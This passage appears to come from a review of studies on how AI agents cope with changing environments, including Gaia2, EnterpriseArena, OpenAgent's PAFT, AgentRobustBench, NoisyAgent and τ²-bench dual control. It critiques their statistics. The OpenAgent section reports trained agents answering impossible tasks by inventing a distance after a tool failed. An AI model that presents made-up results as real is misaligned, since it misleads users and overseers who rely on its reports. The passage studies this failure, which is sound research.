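Gemini 3 Pro came first on the smallest and largest grids but third on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that a model's success depends on how well its strategy suits the conditions. This is plausible, since strategies did differ: GPT-5 mini used more of its early steps to gather information than the other leading models did. But the changes in rank are weak evidence for it, because the gaps between models were small. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as the 14 points between the two Gemini models on the middle grid would arise by chance about one time in seven, and GPT-5 mini beat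 GPT-5.2 on the largest grid by only 15 wins to 13.

The researchers also varied one disturbance at a time and found that more noise or more frequent relocation sometimes helped. They ran only five games per setting, so a single win changed the success rate by 20 percentage points.

The game only partly tests whether agents notice changes, because they read in the prompt that the world may change and see environmental shifts recorded in a log. It also provides little evidence about how agents handle the change at step 100. The successful runs of the four better models lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most of them probably ended before that change. The main results include no games without disturbances, so they don't show how much of the failure came from changing conditions and how much from the difficulty of the puzzle.

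### Events that don't wait for the agent

The tests by Ye and by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka advance only when the agent takes a turn, so an agent is not penalized for being slow. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a phone with twelve apps, where messages arrive on their own schedule and the clock runs while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, contrasts this with Vending-Bench, an earlier test in which the agent runs a vending-machine business and time advances only when it acts.

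Gaia2's Adaptability and Time tasks are the most relevant to changing conditions. In one Adaptability task, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend and must update the calendar if she proposes another time. In one Time task, it asks colleagues to say who will order a cab and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Search and Execution tasks mainly require the agent to look things up or make changes over many steps.

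In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 128 Gaia2 tasks, about 32 of each kind. The table combines their October 2026 results with older ones from Froger and colleagues.

| Model and scaffold | Result from | Search | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), ReAct | September 2025 | 79.6% | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, ReAct | September 2025 | 60.6% | 62.1% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
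| Gemini 3 Flash, ReAct | October 2026 | 84.4% | 50.0% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReAct | October 2026 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, POrchestra | October 2026 | 87.5% | 59.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% |

The columns contain different tasks, so lower scores on Adaptability do not by themselves measure how much changing conditions hurt performance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with ReAct scored the same on Adaptability as on Execution.

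The evidence about speed is stronger, because Froger and colleagues ran the same Time tasks with the clock stopped while the model generated its answers. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. So an agent can notice an event and choose the right response but still act too late.

Gaia2 makes changes fairly easy to notice. Its scaffold adds alerts about important events to the agent's history, and a request may state in advance what to do if someone replies. The Adaptability tasks therefore mainly test whether the agent revises its actions after a change, which also depends on the scaffold. Feng and colleagues tested AutoAgents, which fixes its sub-agents' roles before work begins, with three models, and it scored 0% on Adaptability with all of them. Their own system, POrchestra, which lets a sub-agent pause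 and request new instructions, had the highest Adaptability score with each model. However, there are only about 32 tasks, so each one accounts for about 3 percentage points.

It is unclear how well the strongest current models handle Adaptability and Time, because published scores lag behind model releases. In June 2026, GPT-5 (high) still led Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* with 42.1% overall, but the newest entry was from September 2025. The *No Reset* study tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in November 2026, but only on Search and Execution.

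### Preparing before conditions turn bad

An agent that notices a crisis at once may still fail if the remedy takes months. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents prepare for crises using EnterpriseArena, a simulated lending company where the agent is chief financial officer for 132 simulated months.

The company starts with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to gather information, then closes the books to get accurate accounts, asks for outside funding, or does nothing. Funding requests succeed less often when markets are bad, and the money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. The economy follows anonymised historical data, and the agent can see past conditions but not future ones.

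Most failures occurred around months 40 to 60, when conditions turned from favourable to adverse. Two finance professionals, with more than 8 and 14 years of experience, survived all 132 months. They raised money early and had built up more than $150 million within about 20 months, which gave them a reserve for a downturn whose timing they could not have known. The spread in their reported borrowing implies that one borrowed about $150 million and the other nothing, so the reserve could be built with or without borrowing.

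Of the eleven models, only Qwen3.5-9B survived most of its runs, four out of five. Its cash peaked at $100 million on average. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived one run in five, but five runs each are too few to establish that the smaller model is better. Five models survived none of their runs. Han and colleagues report that 16% of all model runs survived, but the rates in their table average 19%. The table lists a 50% survival rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is impossible with five runs. That rate fits the reported spread of scores only if the model had two runs.

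Poor preparation may explain these failures, but so may inaction. GPT-5.4 examined the company in the first month, then relied on increasingly outdated information and did nothing in 99% of months. Its runs lasted 43 months on average, while those of Llama-3.3-70B, which never raised any money, lasted 38. A company whose finance chief hardly acts therefore runs out of cash after about 40 months, close to when most failures occurred.

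Han and colleagues did not run a version in which the economy stayed favourable, so it is unclear how many of these companies would have failed without a downturn. They could find out by branching each run before the downturn, as Ye did before each switch, and keeping the economy favourable in one branch. In another branch, they could warn the agent a year ahead. This would show whether the agent failed to raise money in time because it did not foresee the downturn, or would have done nothing even with a better forecast.

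## Experiments that train in one environment and test in another

Researchers who train an agent themselves know which conditions are new to it. They can also train the same model in two ways and compare how much less reliable each version becomes after the same change in environment.

Lv and colleagues trained an agent in one environment and tested it in another in their OpenAgent study, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions about places in Beijing with twelve tools. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model could not answer from memory. The main lookups worked in only one direction, from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number to name. Finding the phone number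 of a named place therefore took two tool calls, and the hardest tasks took six.

The researchers wrote 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks about different places. One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded successful runs. Another learned by reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average. A correct answer earned 0.8 of the reward and correct formatting 0.2. In the unchanged environment, accuracy rose from 29.3% before training to 82.3% with SFT and 91.4% with RL.

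Lv and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Where they repeated a test on several tools, the table gives the average.

| Change | SFT accuracy | SFT ratio to baseline | RL accuracy | RL ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | – | 91.4% | – |
| Results arrive in a new format | 82.2% | 1.00 | 90.5% | 0.99 |
| A tool gets a meaningless name | 65.2% | 0.79 | 86.0% | 0.94 |
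| A familiar tool no longer does its old job | 49.8% | 0.61 | 68.7% | 0.75 |
| A tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 0.67 | 62.5% | 0.68 |
| A tool returns an error | 55.3% | 0.67 | 67.7% | 0.74 |
| An error names a replacement tool | 57.3% | 0.70 | 89.1% | 0.98 |
| A tool uses a new discount rate | 72.7% | 0.88 | 92.4% | 1.01 |
| The order of the lookups is reversed | 39.7% | 0.48 | 43.6% | 0.48 |
| The tools and questions are medical | 59.2% | 0.72 | 87.8% | 0.96 |
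| The request is casual or vague | 78.3% | 0.95 | 74.8% | 0.82 |
| The request contains irrelevant text | 75.2% | 0.91 | 61.0% | 0.67 |

With 880 tasks, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 1.7 points, but this doesn't account for differences another training run might have produced. Many of the tests changed only one tool, which some tasks never needed, so accuracy on the tasks that did need it fell by more than these averages.

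### How the two agents failed

The SFT agent relied heavily on tool names it had memorised. In one test, `get_adult_cost_by_name` kept its name but was now described as calculating only service fees, while another tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, gave the ticket price. The SFT agent's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%, and about 23% of its calls still went to the old tool. The RL agent's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 64.3%, and about 5% of its calls went to the old tool. Just renaming the original tool to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the SFT agent's accuracy by 15 points and the RL agent's by less than one.

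Lv and colleagues conclude that this reliance on names grows as training continues, but their figures only partly support that conclusion. When familiar tools changed their function, the untrained model kept 71% of its baseline accuracy. The SFT agent kept 53% after 200 training steps and 61% after 800, so the harm came early and then lessened. The share kept by the RL agent fell from 89% at step 40 to 75% at step 280, but its accuracy in the same test rose from 48% to 69%.

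The SFT agent also tended to ignore feedback. In one run, the distance tool returned a message that it now required mode 3. The RL agent repeated its call with mode 3, but the SFT agent treated the new mode as changing the roles of the two places and looked up a phone number instead. When an error message named a replacement tool, the RL agent had an active exploration score of at least 0.99, meaning it almost always switched after one failed attempt. The SFT agent scored between 0.12 and 0.32. The untrained model had scored between 0.72 and 1.00, so SFT had weakened an ability the model already had.

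RL helped much less when the feedback contained no instructions. After a plain error message, the RL agent kept 74% of its baseline accuracy and the SFT agent kept 67%. After an empty result, the two were nearly equal. In both tests, the agents could still have gotten the answer from other tools.

Each agent kept about 48% of its baseline accuracy when Lv and colleagues reversed the order of the lookups. A name now led to a phone number, a phone number to coordinates, and coordinates to a name. The tool descriptions gave the new order, but both agents often planned as if the old one still applied. Their results matched partly because of when SFT stopped. At step 600, the SFT agent had kept only 19% of its baseline accuracy, and its accuracy then jumped from 15% to 40%.

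Both agents also answered unanswerable questions, in which the request lacked necessary information or an essential tool failed and had no substitute. After one such tool failure, the SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had worked. In one run, the RL agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. In other runs it correctly declined. Lv and colleagues blame the reward, because every training task had an answer and declining could never earn the points for accuracy. The SFT data also contained only answerable tasks. On tasks with a fatal error, the untrained model declined 12.2% of the time and the SFT agent 0.2%.

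RL's advantage did not extend to reworded requests. When irrelevant text surrounded the question, the SFT agent was 14 points more accurate than the RL agent, although its baseline accuracy was 9 points lower. Lv and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but it shows that RL does not always produce the more robust agent.

### Adding failures to the training data

The SFT agent had learned only from runs in which every tool worked, so Lv and colleagues tried adding runs in which something went wrong. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), has four steps:

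1. Insert an unexpected reply into a successful run, such as a notice that a tool has been replaced, followed by the right corrective action.
2. End other runs with a fatal error that has no workaround, followed by a refusal to answer.
3. Use a language model to reword the names and descriptions of tools without changing what they do.
4. Mix the altered runs with the original ones and fine-tune as before.

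In symbols, the new training set is

D_PAFT = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α G(D_clean)

where G makes the alterations and α is the share of altered runs, normally 0.3. The next table shows results without and with PAFT. Its first three result columns give the change in accuracy as a percentage of the baseline, not in percentage points. For example, −50.4% is the fall from 82.3% to 40.8%, or 41.5 points.

| Training steps | Familiar tool, new function | Error names a replacement | Reversed order, as labelled | Impossible tasks declined |
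|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −67.7% → +28.6% | −48.2% → +26.5% | −39.9% → +22.7% | 0.3% → 99.3% |
| 400 | −53.9% → +5.6% | −45.4% → +4.9% | −32.5% → −2.8% | 0.0% → 97.8% |
| 600 | −51.3% → −2.5% | −46.4% → −2.9% | −33.0% → −10.7% | 0.1% → 99.6% |
| 800 | −50.4% → −4.1% | −45.3% → −5.3% | −28.0% → −9.8% | 0.2% → 99.6% |

The column for reversed order is probably mislabelled. At all four stages, its figures for plain SFT equal the appendix's figures for the move to medical tools. In the appendix, the SFT agent lost 51.8% of its baseline at step 800 when the order was reversed, not the 28.0% shown in the column. If the column shows the medical test, it is unknown whether PAFT helps with reversed dependencies. The figures for replacement tools also differ from those in the appendix, where the largest loss at step 800 was 40.6%.

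The numbers at step 200 are probably positive because the baseline was low, not because agents worked better after the environment changed. Plain SFT had reached only 65.6% accuracy in the unchanged environment by then, compared with 82.3% at step 800. If Lv and colleagues compared each PAFT agent with plain SFT at the same step, +28.6% at step 200 means an accuracy of about 84%, and −4.1% at step 800 means about 79%. The PAFT agent would then have become only slightly worse between the two steps.

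Plain SFT's baseline accuracy at step 200 was also oddly low. Surrounding the question with irrelevant text raised it from 65.6% to 84.7% and increased the average number of tool calls from 2.2 to 3.0. The model had apparently been stopping too early on ordinary questions, and almost any change to the familiar pattern made it continue.

Lv and colleagues also varied the share of altered runs and tried each kind of alteration alone, always at 800 steps.

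| Training data | Familiar tool, new function | Error names a replacement | Reversed order, as labelled | Impossible tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alterations, α = 0.2 | −6.9% | −7.7% | −15.8% | 90.4% |
| All alterations, α = 0.3 | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| All alterations, α = 0.4 | −5.3% | −7.8% | −11.1% | 96.4% |
| Unexpected replies only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
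| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

Each change in training mainly fixed the kind of failure it resembled. After practicing with unexpected replies, the agent learned to use a replacement tool but not to decline an impossible task, although both situations begin with an error. It learned to decline only when the training data contained refusals.

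Lv and colleagues generated the training alterations without using the specific variations in the test, but training and testing shared the same general kinds of trouble, which limits what the headline results show. If the third column shows the medical test, it is the best evidence of wider transfer, because rewording tools in the Beijing data reduced the loss in a new domain from 28.0% to 10.6%.

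Lv and colleagues don't report PAFT's accuracy in the unchanged environment, so its effect on accuracy there is unknown. They also don't report how often it declined tasks it could have done. But the first two columns imply accuracies of just under 80%, so it can't have declined more than about a fifth of the solvable tasks in those tests.

### Training in varied environments

Roboticists often train a robot's controller in a simulator, then find that real cameras and motors behave differently. One standard remedy, domain randomization, varies the simulator during training so that the controller learns to tolerate differences. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success from 2017, in which a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Later work widened the range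 of variation as the controller improved, and transferred skills for handling a Rubik's Cube from a simulated hand to a real robot hand.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) applied this idea to tool use. It has 199 tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance, including typos, duplicate tool names, misleading tool information and runtime errors. In the tasks with misleading information, a user might ask for the cheapest option when a tool with "Budget" in its name is the more expensive one. In the tasks with runtime errors, the first call always fails and the benchmark scores the agent's next response.

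The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RL on about 4,000 examples with altered requests, tool lists and tool information. They left out runtime errors to see whether the training would still help the model handle them.

| Version of the 3B model | No disturbance | Misleading tool information | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| SFT on clean examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
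| RL on clean examples | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| RL on varied examples | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Varied training did not detectably lower scores on undisturbed tasks, but with 199 tasks the 95% interval around each score is about ±6.5 points. It reduced the loss from runtime errors by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. Zhou and colleagues present this as transfer to an unseen disturbance, but the model lost only 23.7 points before any tool training. By this measure, varied training mostly undid harm that RL on clean examples had caused, although its accuracy was 4 points higher than the untrained model's.

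The agent improved mainly because it gave up less often. Out of 1,194 attempts with a runtime error, the number in which it made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 460. The scoring rewards this persistence. An agent gets full credit for repeating the right call even after a message that its credentials are invalid or expired, when telling the user might be more useful. The agent trained on clean examples recovered in 47.7% of cases after a single timeout, but in 14.6% when timeouts recurred on up to three attempts.

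In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether training an agent on some disturbances also helps it handle others. They trained one agent on altered requests and tool lists, and another on an equally large training set that also included misleading tool information. When tool information was misleading, accuracy was 18.8% for an agent trained without disturbances, 23.0% for the first agent and 30.3% for the second. Training on the other disturbances alone therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement seen when training also included misleading information.

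### Training with noisy users and tools

Tasks that need only one tool call can't show whether an agent stays on task through a long conversation. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (May 2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues trained agents on whole conversations with vague or inconsistent users and with tools that failed, left out data or returned wrong facts. They call the method NoisyAgent and tested it with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

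Training starts without noise. For each task, the agent makes many attempts in parallel, and the researchers gradually add noise to as many as half of them. They compare noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, because otherwise training would reward some attempts for having an easier environment rather than for good behaviour. When the gap in success between clean and noisy attempts drops below 5 points, the noise becomes more frequent and severe.

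The table gives average success over the six domains of τ²-bench and VitaBench, and the noisy scores come from AgentNoiseBench. "Ordinary RL" means GSPO, the RL algorithm NoisyAgent builds on, without noise in training.

| Model and training | Success without noise | Success with noise | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL | 28.6% | 22.1% | 0.77 |
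| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary RL | 35.9% | 27.5% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 0.85 |

Ordinary RL improved the agents' success both with and without noise but left the robustness ratio almost unchanged. Training with noise raised the ratio by about 0.09. It also raised success above the level reached with ordinary RL, by between 1 and 2 points in tests without noise. In tests with noise, the gain was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger.

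The results depend heavily on how noise is added during training. On VitaBench's delivery tasks, tested without noise, Qwen3-8B scored 13.75% before training, 21.25% after ordinary RL and 22.25% with NoisyAgent. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every training attempt, it scored only 14.75%, losing nearly all the benefit of training. Dropping the gradual schedule lowered the score by less than a point.

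Many of the gains came from completing requests that the untrained agent left unfinished. In one retail task, a customer asked to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained agent found both orders and got her confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never made the return. The trained agent made both returns. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 78% of the 23 tasks in that domain that only the trained agent completed. Training also made the agent more expensive to run, roughly doubling its output from about 1,900 to 3,900 tokens per retail task even without noise.

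Chen and colleagues did not test NoisyAgent on kinds of noise absent from training. The training tasks also came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, according to an appendix, so the agents may have practised on the tasks used to test them. Agents trained with ordinary RL had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. But the results don't show how NoisyAgent would perform in a new shop or with a new type of fault. Zhou and colleagues offer better evidence on unseen disturbances, though from simpler tasks and with smaller gains.

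Moving to an entirely new environment is harder still. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by RL in one of four text environments (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated household and a science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. As scores rose in the training environment, they fell in the unseen ones. Training on the puzzle prepared the agent for the laboratory better than training in the household did, although the household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

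Liu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information the agent must read and the difficulty of planning. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern by correlation, so the researchers also intervened by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent read in training. This consistently improved its results in other environments. Such variation is easy to add, and it might also help Lv and colleagues' RL agent, which handled irrelevant text badly.

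### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Two of these studies found that agents trained by RL handle errors better than agents trained by SFT. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the SFT agent almost never recovered from a runtime error, while the agent trained by RL on clean examples recovered about a third of the time. Lv and colleagues found the largest difference between RL and SFT when the error message included instructions for what to do next.

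In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) found a much smaller difference. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public collections of tool calls and on a mixture of all three. When models were trained and tested on the same collection, SFT was best in 15 of 18 cases. When the training and test sets differed, RL was best in 29 of 54 cases, SFT in 19, and SFT followed by RL in 6. RL's average advantage over SFT was less than one point.

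That average includes 18 cases in which the model trained on the mixture, which contained examples from the test collection. In the other 36 cases, RL's average advantage was 1.4 points, but individual results ranged from 34 points worse than SFT to 29 points better. RL did especially well after training on Glaive, which is mostly ordinary conversation, and sometimes very badly after training on ToolACE. The choice of data could therefore matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

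The type of SFT matters too. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. When they retrained all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the three collections was 3.5 to 7.6 points lower. Lv and colleagues retrained all the weights and used a learning rate thirty times higher for SFT than for RL, so some of the damage they attribute to SFT may come from how they applied it.

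These findings suggest that RL does better partly because it preserves what a model can already do. Before training, the 7B model usually followed an instruction to switch tools, and the 3B model recovered from 37% of runtime errors. SFT on clean examples badly weakened the first ability and nearly eliminated the second, while RL kept most of both. RL also lets an agent practise on situations its own mistakes create, an approach the imitation-learning theory supports. In the OpenAgent experiments, the RL agent received error codes when its calls failed, while the SFT agent saw only successful runs. PAFT shows that SFT agents can also learn to handle errors if their training data contain them.

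### What carries over to larger models

The falls in the OpenAgent study are probably a poor guide to how far frontier models would fall. A small model trained on twelve tools and one kind of question is likely to memorise the tools' names and order. Developers of frontier models train on far more varied tasks, which should make memorised patterns less useful. Lv and colleagues found the same trends when they replaced the simulated distance tool with a real map service and retrained both agents. This shows that the failures don't depend on simulated replies, but the agents were still small and narrowly trained.

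Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 33 points when tool information was misleading and 28 when there were runtime errors. With runtime errors, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 29 points and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 38. Greater size alone therefore did not solve the problem. However, o4-mini is far behind the strongest current models, and the scoring rewarded one particular response to an error.

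Small models' results are a better guide to the kinds of failure to expect in frontier models than to the size of those failures. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also mishandled silent faults in ToolMaze. But a warning in the prompt greatly improved Gemini's results, so Gemini already had some of the ability that a 7B model had to learn through PAFT. A better prompt may do for a frontier model part of what retraining does for a small one. None of these studies trained a frontier model, so the benefit of varied or noisy training at that scale is unknown.

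The results apply most directly to companies that fine-tune small open models for their own tools. Suppose the online shop trains such a model on recordings of successful returns. In every recording, `order_id` is the right field, the lookup finds the order and the customer gets an answer. The OpenAgent results give the shop good reason to add recordings in which a tool has a new name, an error points to a replacement, or the agent has to tell the customer that it can't complete the return. The shop should also keep some kinds of failure only for testing, since an agent that handles the failures it was trained on may still fail on others.

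## Experiments in which the user also acts: dual control

In dual control, the agent and the user each have tools that change a shared system. For example, when a customer's phone has no signal, a support agent can look up her account but can't operate her phone. It has to tell her what to check and which settings to change, then rely on what she reports. In single control, as at the imaginary shop's returns desk, the user only talks. An agent that handles returns well may become less reliable when it has to do much of the work through another person.

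*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) is the standard test of dual control. It keeps τ-bench's retail and airline domains, where only the agent has tools, and adds a telecom domain where the user has tools too.

### A phone the agent can't touch

The telecom agent has 13 tools for reading and changing customer records, and the simulated user has 30 tools for a mock phone. Half of the user's tools read something, such as the status bar, and half change something, such as airplane mode. The user is told to use a tool only when the agent asks, to do one thing at a time and never to invent a result.

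In one task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for hours because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The agent finds his customer record, which lists an active account, and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. Smith calls a tool that reports the phone's network status. The output also describes the SIM card as invalid, but he mentions only airplane mode and the missing signal because the agent asked only about those. He turns airplane mode off and still has no signal, so the agent has to ask about the SIM card before it can tell him to take the card out and put it back.

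Barres and colleagues also ran this task with no user, giving the agent all the phone's tools. The agent read the full network status itself, so it saw the invalid SIM card at once. It turned off airplane mode and reseated the card with two tool calls. No real agent could reseat a card in someone else's phone, so this mode is useful only for measurement.

A program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that breaks something, a list of the tool calls that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. The faults fall into 15 groups, and a task contains at most one from each group. This gives 2,285 possible tasks, from which the researchers chose 114 with two to nine faults each. The program confirms that the listed repairs solve each task and that the problem remains until all of them are done. An agent passes if the phone and account end up in the right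 state, whatever steps it took.

### The formal model

Barres and colleagues describe dual control as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because two players choose their own actions, and partially observable because neither sees everything. It is a Markov process because what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. They write it as

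(S, {A_i}, {O_i}, T, R, U, M), where i is the agent or the user

S is the set of possible states, each made up of the agent's database, the user's phone and the conversation history. A_i is what player i can do, and O_i is what player i can observe. T gives the new state and observation after each action, and R is a reward that depends on the state. U contains the instructions for both players, and M is the set of messages they can exchange. Only one player acts at a time.

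`toggle_airplane_mode` belongs to A_user in dual control and to A_agent when there is no user. The phone, the faults and the definition of success are the same in both modes.

Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can find the best strategies for every Dec-POMDP in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even with just two players and a limited number of steps. This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the telecom tasks are hard.

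The theorem concerns how the effort grows across all problems that fit the model, including contrived ones, so it doesn't apply to 114 particular tasks that need between 1 and 12 actions each. It also covers choosing strategies for two players who can't freely share what they see. In the telecom tasks, the user's role is fixed, so only the agent's strategy has to be chosen, and the two can talk after every action. If the user reported everything he saw, the agent would face an ordinary planning problem with one decision-maker. Finally, the theorem is about finding the best strategy, but the agent only needs one that restores service, and its policy document outlines procedures for common problems.

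### What moving to dual control cost

Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the telecom tasks in three modes, with four runs per task. GPT-4.1 also played the user. They report that success fell from the first mode to the second by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The no-user rates in the table are inferred from these drops.

| Mode | Who operates the phone | What the agent has at the start | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
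|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user | Agent | A ticket with the problem and the criteria for success | about 52% | about 67% |
| Dual control | User | The user's complaint | 34% | 42% |
| Dual control, solution supplied | User | The complaint and every tool call needed | above 34% | above 42% |

These falls are too large to be due to chance. Even if the two modes had used different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 7 points. But the evidence that dual control lowered o4-mini's performance more is weak, because the robustness ratios are almost the same, at 0.65 for GPT-4.1 and 0.63 for o4-mini.

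The drop between the first two modes includes every effect of having a user, not just the effect of the user's actions. With no user, the agent doesn't have to ask questions or word instructions, no simulated user can make a mistake, and the agent has a ticket that states when the customer will consider the problem solved. To isolate dual control, researchers would need a fourth mode, absent from τ²-bench, in which the customer still describes the problem and answers questions but the agent operates the phone. Some of the drop would probably occur in that mode too, so having the user act probably accounts for less than the full 18 or 25 points.

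Comparing the second and third modes shows how much an agent loses by having to work out the solution. Supplying the solution helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. Because the agent already had the solution in the third mode, the remaining failures must have arisen while it was carrying out the plan or guiding the user through it, or from the simulated user itself.

Comparing scores across domains does not isolate the effect of dual control, because the domains differ in their policies, tools and number of steps, as well as in who acts. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on telecom (49%) as on airline, but its chance of solving a task on every try fell faster on telecom as the number of tries increased.

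### How a second pair of hands adds failures

John Smith's unreported SIM card shows one way dual control makes a task harder. The user had looked at the information, but it never entered the agent's history. The agent can recover by asking, which takes another exchange, or it can conclude too soon that it has tried everything. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), which tested a method for checking an agent's actions before it takes them, giving up too early is the main failure on telecom tasks.

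The agent's instructions to the user can also fail. A malformed tool call returns an error, but a vague request in ordinary language can still get an answer. The simulated user is told to refuse requests for several actions at once and to ask for them one at a time, so an agent that sends a list of five steps has to start again. A real customer might instead do the first three and skip the rest.

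The models that play users also make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which tests these models, describes a telecom conversation in which Gemma-26B, as the user, reported that a picture message had gone through, although no tool result showed this and the last relevant check had failed. An agent that believed the report would close the case with the phone still broken.

The agent can catch such mistakes by asking the user to check again after each repair. Skipping this step is riskier in dual control, since the agent doesn't see the results of the user's tools. If it isn't sure that the user turned off airplane mode, it can't safely repeat the request, because the tool is a toggle and using it a second time would turn airplane mode back on if the first use had worked.

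### Success by number of actions

Barres and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how many actions the solution required. Both models' success rates fell as the number of actions rose, with or without a user. In dual control, the rates were close to zero above seven actions. The models did better overall without a user, but the gap between the two modes shrank from about 30–40 percentage points on shorter tasks to less than 20 on the longest.

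Absolute drops shrink as success rates approach zero, so this smaller gap doesn't show that dual control matters less in long tasks. The robustness ratio suggests that it matters more, because the models kept almost none of their no-user success on the longest tasks, compared with nearly two-thirds over all tasks. Barres and colleagues conclude more cautiously that long tasks are hard in both modes, so communication with the user is not the only bottleneck.

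The number of actions also varied with the type of problem. Lost service took 2.3 actions on average to repair, mobile data problems 4.3 and picture message problems 6.0. Every task that needed more than eight actions was about picture messages. These tasks often require the agent to repair the service or data connection first, so they may be harder for reasons other than length. There were also few long tasks (only 18 of the 114 had seven or more faults), which makes it difficult to interpret the finding that GPT-4.1 overtook o4-mini on no-user tasks with ten or more actions.

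### Personas, policies and errors by the simulated user

Barres and colleagues randomly assigned the user in each telecom task an easy persona, a hard persona or no persona. The easy persona was a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and knows the basic settings. The hard persona was a 64-year-old retired librarian who is easily flustered and worries that rebooting the phone will delete her photos.

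The agents tended to do better with the easy persona than with the hard one. Surprisingly, they did no better with no persona than with the hard one, and sometimes did worse. Barres and colleagues take this as a reason to test agents with well-defined personas. But each of the three conditions had only about 38 tasks, and the tasks differed between conditions, so a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Running every task under all three conditions would give a much clearer answer.

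The researchers also tested a more detailed policy document, with a specific workflow for each type of problem. It slightly improved success in dual control and with no user, but lowered success when the agent already had the solution. The researchers suggest that a workflow confuses an agent that has been given the exact steps.

Two annotators reviewed each conversation in a sample for errors by the simulated user. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

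| Domain | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone tools, which limit what the user can do and give it real results to report. The difference in total errors is convincing, but the difference in critical errors is weak evidence because it rests on only six conversations in retail and three in telecom. According to the caption of the published table, telecom had no critical errors, although the table lists three.

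These errors account for a small part of the ablation's result. If they made 6% of conversations impossible to complete and were spread evenly, they would have caused about 3 points of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop and about 4 points of o4-mini's 25-point drop.

### From 49% to 99%

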